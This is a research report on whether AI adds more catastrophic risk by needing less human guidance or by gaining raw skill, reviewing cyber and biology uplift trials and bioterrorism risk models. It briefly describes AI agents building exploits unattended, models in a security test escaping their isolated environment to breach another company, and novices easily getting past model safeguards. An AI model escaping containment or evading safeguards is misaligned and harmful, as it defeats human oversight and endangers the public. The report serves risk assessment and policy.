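# Does AI become more dangerous by needing less human guidance or by gaining skill?

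## What it means for a model to need less guidance

AI models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. The same abilities can help people break into networks or build weapons, and a model can also do damage by accident during ordinary work. Developers, governments and outside researchers therefore try to estimate how much each new model adds to catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on a very large scale. For regulatory purposes, Anthropic, which makes Claude, counts a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion as harm on this scale.

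As models improve, they can do harder tasks, and the people using them have to know, do and check less. New models usually bring both changes at once, which makes it hard to tell which adds more risk. A company worried mainly about skill would watch what experts can do with a model, while one worried mainly about independence would watch what happens when an amateur or nobody is in charge.

Two studies from RAND, a nonprofit research institute, tested people and an AI agent on the same cybersecurity challenges. The challenges were "Capture the Flag" exercises, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system. In the first study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, researchers gave them to 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026, half with AI tools and half without. Some participants were novices and others had technical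 training, including a few with a background in security. Those with AI used the leading models of August 2025 as chatbots, asking questions and acting on the answers. Neither the novices nor the technical users made much progress on the harder challenges in eight hours, and AI made no statistically significant difference. In the second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a version of Claude that runs commands on a computer by itself. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the person in charge did little beyond dealing with frozen processes.

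The agent ran on newer models than the participants had, so that contrast reflects changes in the model's skill as well as in the software around it and the person's part in the work. Separating these changes requires some definitions.

A model's raw skill is the hardest task it can do with all the help it needs. Guidance is the help a person gives while the model works, by choosing the next step, spotting errors and correcting course. We can think of a model's need for guidance as the gap between the hardest task it can complete with full help and the hardest it can complete with none. If raw skill rises but the gap stays the same, the gains go to people who can already supply the help. If the gap narrows while raw skill stays the same, the main beneficiaries are people who can't supply any help.

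Scaffolding is software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop for acting repeatedly. A model with scaffolding that takes many actions toward a goal is an agent. When a chatbot suggests a command, the user has to run it and paste back the error message; scaffolding does both automatically. It can make a system more capable than the bare model, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, but it doesn't have to be elaborate. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes putting Anthropic's model in an isolated environment with a piece of software and a one-paragraph request to find a security flaw. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training left similar requests running overnight and found a complete, working attack program in the morning. The previous model, Opus 4.6, had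 almost never built such a program on its own. Most of the gain probably came from the model, since Carlini and colleagues had used the same simple scaffold in earlier bug-hunting work.

### What a person supplies

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and sorted the decisions in each into planning (what to do, what counts as done) and execution (which files to change, which commands to run). People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The model took more actions per instruction when the user knew the subject better, about 12 for users whom a classifier rated as experts and five for novices.

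Someone also has to notice when the work has gone wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that untrained users fail at this because, without knowledge of the field, they cannot tell a sound instruction from a faulty one. The coding data fit that view. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those led by experts still ended in verified success, compared with 4% of those led by novices.

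Models have been taking over this job too. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* describes the International AI Safety Report 2026's finding that agents lost track of where they were in an operation and could not recover from simple errors. That finding was soon out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a security test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face. In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno judges that the models did much of this on their own.

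A person's involvement can also make the result worse. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments and found that models working alone often did better than novices using the same models.

The last contribution is physical. An agent working on software needs little of it beyond a password or an access key. Laboratory work requires more, because much of it depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and struggle to write down. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, divides this knowledge into the muscle memory of handling equipment, unwritten adjustments that a colleague could explain, and knowledge that emerges when several specialties combine. He expects AI assistants to help with the second and third kinds but do little for muscle memory, at least until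 laboratory robots improve. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is more doubtful. She cites a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan that received detailed protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon and still needed five years to produce it, even though the original designers worked alongside the staff for part of that time. A model that needs no guidance for software work may therefore still need considerable human help with laboratory work.

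### How needing less guidance could raise risk

The most familiar danger is that more people become able to attempt a harm. Researchers call this lowering the floor, meaning that a person needs less skill to cause a given harm. Raising the ceiling means increasing the worst harm that the most capable people can cause. Sandbrink drew this distinction for biology in 2023. He expected language models mainly to spread existing capabilities to more people, and specialized biological design tools mainly to raise the ceiling. He worried most about the combination, because it could enable many people to cause the more severe harms.

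The case for worrying about how little skill a user needs rests on how many unskilled people there are. A reader commenting on *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a deliberately crude calculation. If one person in a million would kill millions given the chance, the United States has about 300 such people among its 300 million residents, but only 0.2 among its 200,000 people with biology doctorates. The calculation assumes that murderous intent is equally common in both groups and leaves out how much more likely a trained person is to succeed.

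Studies of the floor usually measure uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources such as the internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that trials do not always find. These trials also cannot measure harm that nobody asked an agent to cause, because they compare people who are trying to do a task with and without AI.

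Less need for guidance also lets each person make more attempts. If every attempt needs close supervision, the supervisor's attention limits how many they can make. Carlini and colleagues ran their scaffold about a thousand times on a single operating system for under $20,000, with many copies working in parallel. Experts benefit from this as much as novices do, perhaps more, so novices are not the only reason to worry about models that need less guidance.

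Finally, fewer people check what the model does. This can lead to harm even without a malicious user, because an agent that misreads its task or works around a restriction can go further before anyone notices. In the risk report for Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the model as both more capable and "used more autonomously" than any before it. Reliance on people has also constrained deliberate weapons programs. Sandbrink notes that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret held back the Soviet and Iraqi biological programs. An agent that replaced some of those scientists would ease that difficulty and remove people who might have refused to take part or exposed the program.

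Skill and independence can each affect both the floor and the ceiling. A more skilled model can lower the floor by giving a novice better answers, and a more independent one can raise the ceiling by giving an expert team far more labor.

### The autonomy a model can handle and the autonomy people grant it

Autonomy can mean how far a model is able to carry a task without a person stepping in, or how far someone allows it to. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) focuses on the second meaning. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as a choice that developers make separately from the agent's capability. For example, a very capable agent that must ask before every action has low autonomy, and a weak agent can run unattended if its task is simple enough. The paper names its five levels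 after the role left to the user.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request | Plans and directs the work |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Shares tasks, edits the plan, can take over at any time |
| Consultant | Leads the planning and the work | Gives feedback and preferences |
| Approver | Works alone until something blocks it | Supplies credentials, signs off on consequential actions |
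| Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the logs, can switch the agent off |

Scales like this are old. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five roles, traces them to a ten-level scale for controlling undersea vehicles remotely.

The roles describe what an agent is permitted to do alone, but they also suggest a way to measure how much guidance it needs. In the same essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation." The tester sets a pass mark and runs the agent with no help. If it fails, the tester tries again as an approver, then as a consultant, and so on until the agent passes. This finds the least human involvement the agent needs to succeed, which is close to what "need for guidance" means here. They also show that the top level deserves less attention than it gets, because an agent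 that fails alone but succeeds once a user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that needs no click.

In ordinary use, people grant models less autonomy than the models can handle, a gap that Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) calls a "deployment overhang." The paper reports that the typical stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. That growth was smooth across model releases, but if capability alone had driven it, it should have jumped with each new model. Users' caution offers little protection against an attacker, who can build a scaffold and choose how much autonomy to give the model.

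### The thesis and its rivals

This report examines the thesis that, as models improve, their falling need for guidance adds more to catastrophic risk than their rising raw skill. The argument is that the need for expertise has long kept most people from causing great harm, and automation removes that need. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) makes the general point that the operator no longer needs the relevant expertise once it is built into the machine.

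Records of cybercrime give the thesis some early support. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a man who often typed only vague requests and let the agent work out the rest. In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), analysts found that the number of techniques an attacker used was a poor indicator of how dangerous he was, and that a better one was scaffolding that let the model link the stages of an attack with minimal human input. CyberScoop reports that by September 2026, Anthropic was telling investigators that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

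One rival view is that skilled models in the hands of experts are the greater danger. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that in biology, experts benefit first from a better model because they know what to ask and can judge the answers. Past attackers were often trained, too: the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees, and a senior biodefense researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports some similar evidence from a security competition among 1,078 teams, where agents brought large gains to experienced groups and weaker results to less skilled ones.

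The point about timing is persuasive as advice on what to measure first, but it does not settle which change adds more risk in total. Gains by experts also do not always count against the thesis. An expert who can now do something previously impossible has gained from the model's raw skill, but being able to run fifty attempts without supervising them is a gain from its independence.

The other competing view is that independence cannot be separated from skill. A model can be good or bad at choosing the next step and catching mistakes, so independence is itself a skill, and tests of unaided agents show it rising with other skills. Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's hacking ability to general gains in "code, reasoning, and autonomy," with no training aimed at hacking. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that autonomy on an earlier scale, by Morris and colleagues, rises with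 how general a system's abilities are. Feng and colleagues show that people can withhold autonomy from a capable agent, but this leaves open whether a model can become more independent without becoming more skilled.

The amount of guidance a model needs can vary widely from task to task. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on biology, the model nearly matched leading experts at designing biological sequences. But specialists found it poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones, and every plan it produced when working as an agent had critical flaws. On software, it could work through the night from a single paragraph of instructions.

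## How risk models weigh more attackers against worse attacks

Analysts who estimate the risk of deliberate attacks usually divide the people who might attack into groups, multiply a few quantities for each group, and add up the results:

*expected harm per year = the sum, over all groups, of people in the group × share who are able × share who try in a year × share of attempts that succeed × damage per success*

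Suppose 1 million people have some basic training, and 1% of them could carry out a certain attack. If one in 100,000 of those 10,000 people tries in any given year, half of the attempts work, and each success kills 1,000 people, then the expected harm is 50 deaths a year, although about nine years in ten pass without an attempt.

Because the terms multiply, doubling any one of them doubles that group's contribution, but some terms have more room to grow than others. If half of a group can already carry out an attack, better tools can at most double that share, whereas if only one person in 1,000 can, the share could in principle grow a thousandfold. Damage has no comparable limit short of the world's population. So making attacks easier matters most for people with little training, while making them more damaging matters first for people who can already carry them out.

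| Term | When the floor falls | When the ceiling rises |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | No change | No change |
| Share who are able | Rises, most among the untrained | Little change |
| Share who try | May rise, because the task looks easier | May rise, because the weapon looks more useful |
| Share of attempts that succeed | May rise | May rise |
| Damage per success | Little change | Rises, first for those already able |

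AI could also change who tries to make biological weapons. Sandbrink points out that if AI assistants make a laboratory feat seem more achievable, more people may attempt it, which makes it more likely that one of them succeeds. He also notes that the United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and could harm friendly troops. Design tools that made such weapons more predictable could make them more attractive to governments. Sandbrink expects the distinction between AI assistants and biological design tools to blur. Design tools would also help less skilled people if their designs worked without laboratory testing, and language models may eventually become the best design tools.

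Raw skill and independence can each affect both the floor and the ceiling, so neither column in the table reflects only one of them. The sum counts people, so it needs an extra term when one person can run hundreds of attempts, as in hacking. It also omits unintended harm, because the share of people who try is then zero, which makes the whole product zero however much damage an unsupervised agent does.

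### Long chains favor skilled attackers

The "share who are able" reduces a long series of steps to one number. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models these steps as a chain that an attacker must complete. It assumes that an attacker's chance of passing each step rises along an S-shaped curve with their power, meaning their skill and resources, and that weak attackers vastly outnumber powerful ones. Under these assumptions, whoever completes a long chain is most likely a powerful attacker, despite being outnumbered. As the chain gets shorter, whoever completes it quickly becomes more likely to be a weaker attacker.

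Suppose one expert has a 90% chance of passing each step of an attack, and 1,000 novices each have a 50% chance. If the attack needs 14 steps, the expert has a 23% chance of finishing, and the expected number of successes among all the novices is 0.06. If it needs only seven, the expert's chance rises to 48%, but the expected number of novice successes rises to almost eight. An AI agent that did half of the steps itself would therefore shift the likely attacker from the expert to a novice, even if it made none of the remaining steps easier. Reducing the number of steps people must do is about as close as these risk models come to representing a falling need for human guidance.

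The result depends on the steps being similarly difficult. According to Montague (2023), Sandberg and Nelson conclude that weak actors together pose most of the danger, but caution that one step much harder than the others might overturn this conclusion. Their abstract gives the conclusion only for shorter chains. If each of the 1,000 novices had a one in 10,000 chance of completing a single laboratory step, they could expect at most 0.1 successes in total, however many other steps an agent handled. Whether manual laboratory work is that difficult is one of the main disagreements in biosecurity.

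### A worked example: lone attackers and epidemics

The most detailed public attempt to fill in the formula is *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance. Righetti estimated the chance that one to five people, without the backing of a state or terrorist organization, would engineer a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He drew on case studies, data on other kinds of violence, interviews, and a survey of 46 experts and 22 "superforecasters," people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Many of the experts he interviewed stressed that no single step blocks all attempts today. They described layers of imperfect defenses, so that removing several at once raises the risk far more than removing one.

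Righetti sorted the world's potential attackers into people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else, counting only those who could afford the equipment. He then asked what would happen if AI coaching enabled an extra 10% of STEM graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza within three months and helped them write a satisfactory plan of attack. The arrows in the table show what coaching changes. The last two rows come from multiplying his central estimates.

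| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Of those, able to overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected attacks per 1,000 years | 5.9 → 11.7 | 1.6 → 34.3 | 0.5 → 10.4 |
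| Share of all expected attacks | 74% → 21% | 20% → 61% | 7% → 18% |

Righetti's summary tables label the row on practical obstacles, such as avoiding the police, as the share of people who would be caught or stopped. But his text defines it as the share who succeed, and his headcounts follow that definition. He assumes that coaching doesn't change this share, because AI helps with planning but the people who need it to pass the laboratory stage are less capable on average than those who don't, and the two effects cancel out.

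He assumes that any attack has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, and that an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average. In his simulations, coaching increases the number of people able to carry out such an attack from 89,000 to 981,000. This raises the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

Multiplying the figures in the table gives nearly the same probabilities, 0.16% and 1.1%, but it does not reproduce all of his totals. Each input is a wide range with a long upper tail, and Righetti drew values from those ranges 100,000 times. In any one draw, some group is likely to land well above its typical value, so the typical total is higher than the sum of the typical parts. His median attack rates for the three groups, 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05% a year, add up to 0.5%, but his median for all attacks together is 1%. For deaths, multiplying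 gives a higher total than his. A 0.16% chance of losing 2.5 million people comes to 4,000 deaths a year, twice his figure of 2,000. The 2.5 million is an average, which rare and enormous epidemics pull up, while the 2,000 is the median of the simulated results. The central 90% of those results run from 146 to 35,000, so their average is probably closer to 9,000.

The split between groups is less sensitive to these choices. Whether we use the table or Righetti's own median attack rates, biology PhDs account for about 70% of the risk before coaching and about 20% afterward. Coaching doubles the risk from PhDs but increases the risk from everyone else about twentyfold. People without a biology PhD contribute nearly 90% of the added risk, which is the strongest quantitative support for worrying about AI that helps less skilled attackers.

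Part of that increase comes from Righetti's assumption that twice as many STEM graduates and others will try once people know AI can help them. Without that assumption, coaching raises the risk about fourfold instead of sevenfold, and PhDs still make up a third of it. In his tests, willingness and laboratory success interact strongly. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only STEM graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises to one in a million, but they exceed 100,000 if both rise.

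Coaching also has to be very good before it has this effect, because most people give up. Righetti estimates that about a third of would-be attackers who put in a month of work would continue for three months, and only 8% for a year. In his survey, the median respondent gave STEM graduates a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after twelve. Today's few successes would therefore come mostly from unusually persistent people. To change the total much, AI has to help people succeed before they would normally quit. As AI help for novices improves, it may therefore add little risk for a long time and then a great deal.

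### What happens when the ceiling rises too

In Righetti's second scenario, AI also helps people discover more dangerous viruses. The number of capable people stays at 981,000, but the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic rises from 20% to 30%, and the average death toll rises from 2.5 million to 10 million. Expected deaths reach roughly 50,000 a year.

Coaching multiplied deaths by about seven, and virus discovery multiplied them by a little under four. These multipliers are a fairer way to compare the floor with the ceiling than the number of deaths each step added, which depends on the order of the steps. Virus discovery added almost 40,000 deaths a year and coaching added 12,000, but virus discovery came after coaching had enlarged the pool of attackers. Applied first, virus discovery would have raised deaths from 2,000 to about 7,500 a year, and coaching would then have added well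 over 40,000. Righetti chose the size of both steps, so the figures show how the terms interact but not how fast AI will move each of them.

The 11 reviewers who filled in the same model, six subject experts and five superforecasters, did not all agree about which step matters more. Each spent about five hours on the estimates after reading a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which probably moved their answers closer to his. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% with coaching, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

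The six subject experts alone gave a different pattern. Their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 5,000 to 7,000 with coaching, then to 68,000 with virus discovery. At face value, lowering the floor through coaching would multiply deaths by 1.4, and raising the ceiling through virus discovery would multiply them by almost ten. I would not rely heavily on this, because medians from six people may not be consistent with each other, and the same experts estimated that coaching would triple the chance of an epidemic. But it is a reason not to treat the sevenfold figure as settled.

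The scope of the exercise also gives more weight to the risk of more attackers than to the risk of worse attacks. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could help them most. He excludes governments and any group larger than five, and suggests reading his figures as a lower bound on the total biological risk. A version that included well-funded groups would give more weight to the attackers who would benefit first from AI that makes worse attacks possible.

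### How intent and damage change the answer

How the risk divides between trained and untrained people depends mostly on two assumptions. Righetti assumes that PhDs are 10 times as likely as STEM graduates to try such an attack, and that an epidemic kills the same number of people whoever starts it. The table below shows the results of multiplying his central estimates again with one assumption changed at a time.

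| Assumption | PhDs' share of expected deaths before coaching | After coaching | Rise in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | 74% | 21% | 7 times |
| PhDs as likely to try as STEM graduates are today | 22% | 3% | 17 times |
| PhDs half as likely to try | 12% | 1% | 19 times |
| Epidemics started by PhDs kill 10 times as many | 97% | 72% | 3 times |
| Epidemics started by PhDs kill 100 times as many | Over 99% | 96% | 2 times |

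If skilled people are less likely to want to carry out an attack, the case for worrying about less skilled attackers becomes overwhelming, but the evidence on this is thin. Righetti assumes the opposite, reasoning that biologists are more aware of the option and that people are more willing to attempt something they expect to achieve. The 2001 anthrax attacks fit his assumption, and both groups in the large survey also thought PhDs were far more likely to attempt an attack. But of the 11 reviewers, four argued that people with technical degrees are less prone to radicalization, for example because they are better off, while two argued the opposite.

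Even a modest difference in damage per attack can offset a greater number of attackers. After coaching, PhDs would again account for half of all expected deaths if their epidemics killed about four times as many people on average as other attackers' did. One reviewer thought biologists could cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as STEM graduates, partly because they would choose and handle a virus better.

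This matters more because epidemic deaths have a heavy tail, with a few extreme epidemics accounting for much of the average. Most of the estimates Righetti compared put the average epidemic at 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people cuts that to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. If every group's epidemics are equally likely to be extreme, the tail raises total expected deaths without changing any group's share. If only skilled people can cause extreme epidemics, even a small chance that they do is enough to change the result. For example, PhDs would again account for half of expected deaths if 7% of the epidemics they started killed 100 million people and the rest killed the usual 2.5 million.

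Sandbrink gives a reason to think the worst attacks could become more severe. Some biologists have proposed that natural pathogens face a trade-off between spreading easily and killing their hosts, and biological design tools might let people make pathogens that do both. He expects such work to demand considerable skill, time and resources at first, which would limit the worst attacks to experts. Better AI assistants would then weaken that limit.

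### Whom to measure first

These models also bear on a practical dispute about testing. The dispute intensified after a trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), found that AI help did not significantly raise the share of novices who completed a core set of laboratory tasks. Some people found the result reassuring, while others replied that researchers had tested the wrong group.

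The argument for testing novices is that there are so many of them. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits. It places most of the risk with the many people and groups who would be motivated if the means became widely available. The record does not support so strong a claim, because terrorists have also had reasons to avoid contagious weapons, which can kill their own side and are harder to use than explosives. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists toward chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread from person to person. If such reasons persist, many people who gain the ability will never use it.

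Those who favor testing experts first argue that a trial with novices gives a late warning. If experts benefit from a new capability before novices do, they may have been using it for years by the time a trial finds that novices have improved.

Righetti's figures suggest that both sides are partly right, since novices' gains are larger but come after experts' gains. If AI first doubles PhDs' laboratory success and helps nobody else, total risk rises by about three-quarters, and a trial with novices detects none of that increase. If the same help later reaches everyone else on the scale he describes, total risk rises to seven times its original level. Experts also have less room to improve at completing the task, because their success rate starts at 20% and can rise at most fivefold. Beyond that, AI can make them more dangerous only by increasing the damage they cause, the number of attempts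 they make or their willingness to try.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial found AI making novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. Multiplying laboratory success by five for both groups without PhDs in Righetti's model, with everything else unchanged, also doubles the risk. The two results are not independent, since Righetti drew on an earlier survey of forecasters, and the forecast also counts accidents. But in both, large gains by novices produce smaller increases in total risk while experts still account for most of it.

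Researchers can test both novices and experts. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by one of the people who ran the trial, says the trial was valuable because it established how well novices do now, which had been a major point of disagreement. Researchers can use that result to interpret any larger effect they find later. The paper also calls on researchers to start piloting ways to measure gains by experts, because those trials will be much harder to design.

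The historical cases cited on the experts' side are more ambiguous than the scientists' degrees suggest. Aum Shinrikyo's lead scientist had a doctorate in virology, but Sandbrink reports that one suspected reason for the cult's failures was that he did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. Al-Qaeda's lead scientist on anthrax was a microbiologist who specialized in food production. Both men were trained scientists working outside their specialties, and they lacked the kind of knowledge that an AI assistant could plausibly supply. A trial that recruited only complete beginners or only specialists in the task would miss people like them.

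## Trials of novices given AI help in biology

The trial at the center of this dispute was the first large one to put novices in a real laboratory. In earlier public studies, including those by RAND and OpenAI in 2024, participants mostly looked for information or wrote plans, but someone who can write a good plan may be unable to carry it out.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The trial consisted of 39 four-hour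 sessions over eight weeks.

The tasks modeled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. Participants also had to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately, as a warm-up, and measure quantities of RNA. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

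| Task | Succeeded with internet only | Succeeded with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Active Site's main measure, chosen in advance, was completion of all three core tasks. Four of 77 people completed them with AI and five of 76 without it, which was not a significant difference. The clearest gain was in cell culture, where the difference fell just short of statistical significance across all participants. Among those who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it, which was a significant difference. The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner.

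Completion rates don't show how far people got before they failed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the trial's full write-up, divides the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed each step except the last step of cloning. The researchers also fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences between people. It estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Both intervals range from a sizable loss to more than a doubling, and the researchers used this analysis only after the planned one had yielded so few successes.

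### How much nine successes can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so chance could easily have changed the result. One more success in the AI group would have made the two groups equal, and two more would have put that group ahead. Active Site had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%) and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling.

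Missing a doubling in novices' success may matter less than it seems. In Righetti's risk model, doubling the laboratory success of everyone without a biology PhD raises the total risk by only about a quarter, and their success would have to rise fivefold to double the total risk. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots had no effect that large. If AI had given novices a 27% chance of finishing, about 21 of the 77 would have finished. Only four did, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 13%.

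Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Their median forecasts were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, while virologists expected 30% and 40%. The virologists seem to have underestimated how hard their work is for beginners, with or without AI, though with so few of them the difference may be noise.

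Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters expected 7% of a group given AI help to finish if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

The successes also clustered in a few people. In the internet group, 12% produced the virus and 18% completed the cloning. If success at one were unrelated to success at the other, about 2% of the group would have managed both, but 6.6% did. Dropouts explain part of this, since someone who left early failed at everything afterward, but some participants were also much better at the work than others. AI did not obviously narrow that gap. A test of nonverbal reasoning predicted success at cell culture about as strongly in the AI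 group as in the internet group, although the link was statistically clear only in the internet group. If the AI had required little from its users, such differences between them should have mattered less.

A smaller trial had the opposite problem, because its task was too easy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with 10 employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used only the internet, and five also used OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. Each had about three days to put a supplied gene into bacteria and get them to make a protein. On the first attempt, three people finished with AI and one without. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without, and chemical analysis confirmed the protein for three and two of them,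 respectively.

In the pilot, experts also helped anyone who got stuck, sometimes with writing a prompt. That makes it hard to tell how the novices would have done alone, as a lone attacker would have to work. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such trials should focus on recording how people use AI and where they go wrong, and should not expect a statistically significant answer.

### The same comparison on a computer

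AI helps novices much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and each typically did one longer task, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

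Accuracy was about 5% for novices without AI and just over 17% for those with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, compares odds rather than accuracy. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. On the other, a long virology problem, novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without. Everyone received the key scientific paper for that problem, and the researchers suspect this removed much of the advantage, because AI would otherwise have helped people find it. The researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so this result is less reliable than the others.

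Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets for which the researchers had expert scores. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, they scored 28%, compared with 22% for experts and 5% for novices without AI. On questions about human pathogens, they scored 41% and experts 31%. Experts scored higher in molecular biology, with 33% to the novices' 25%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI or ask colleagues. Experts with the same models might have scored higher than the novices, so these results do not show that expertise no longer matters.

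Many novices with AI nevertheless scored lower than the models did alone. In molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25%, while a model alone scored 49%. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the scores were 42% and 61%. On the human pathogen questions, novices with AI tied with the average model. They clearly beat the models only on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, where they scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But a few participants had found some of those questions posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting answers to them early.

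The participants' notes suggest why they held the models back. Most tried to check what a model told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Checking helps only if the checker can recognize a right answer, and these participants judged even their own answers poorly. When novices with AI said they were completely certain, their accuracy averaged about 45%.

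This comparison is the strongest sign in biology that some work no longer benefits from a person's involvement. It covers well-defined questions, which include all the information needed to answer them. Getting past the models' safeguards also took little skill. About 90% of participants with AI gave no indication of finding this difficult, although some had experience testing models.

### What the novices could not supply

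The participants in Active Site's laboratory used similar models and gained far less. Part of the reason is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details, while a novice whose cells are dying has to notice what is relevant and ask about it clearly. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though looking at cells is one of the main ways to judge whether they are healthy. Some participants hardly used AI.

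However, neither the amount of text a person exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success at cell culture. People who are struggling may ask for more help, which could hide a benefit of heavier use, but the result gives little support to the idea that novices only needed to ask more often to succeed.

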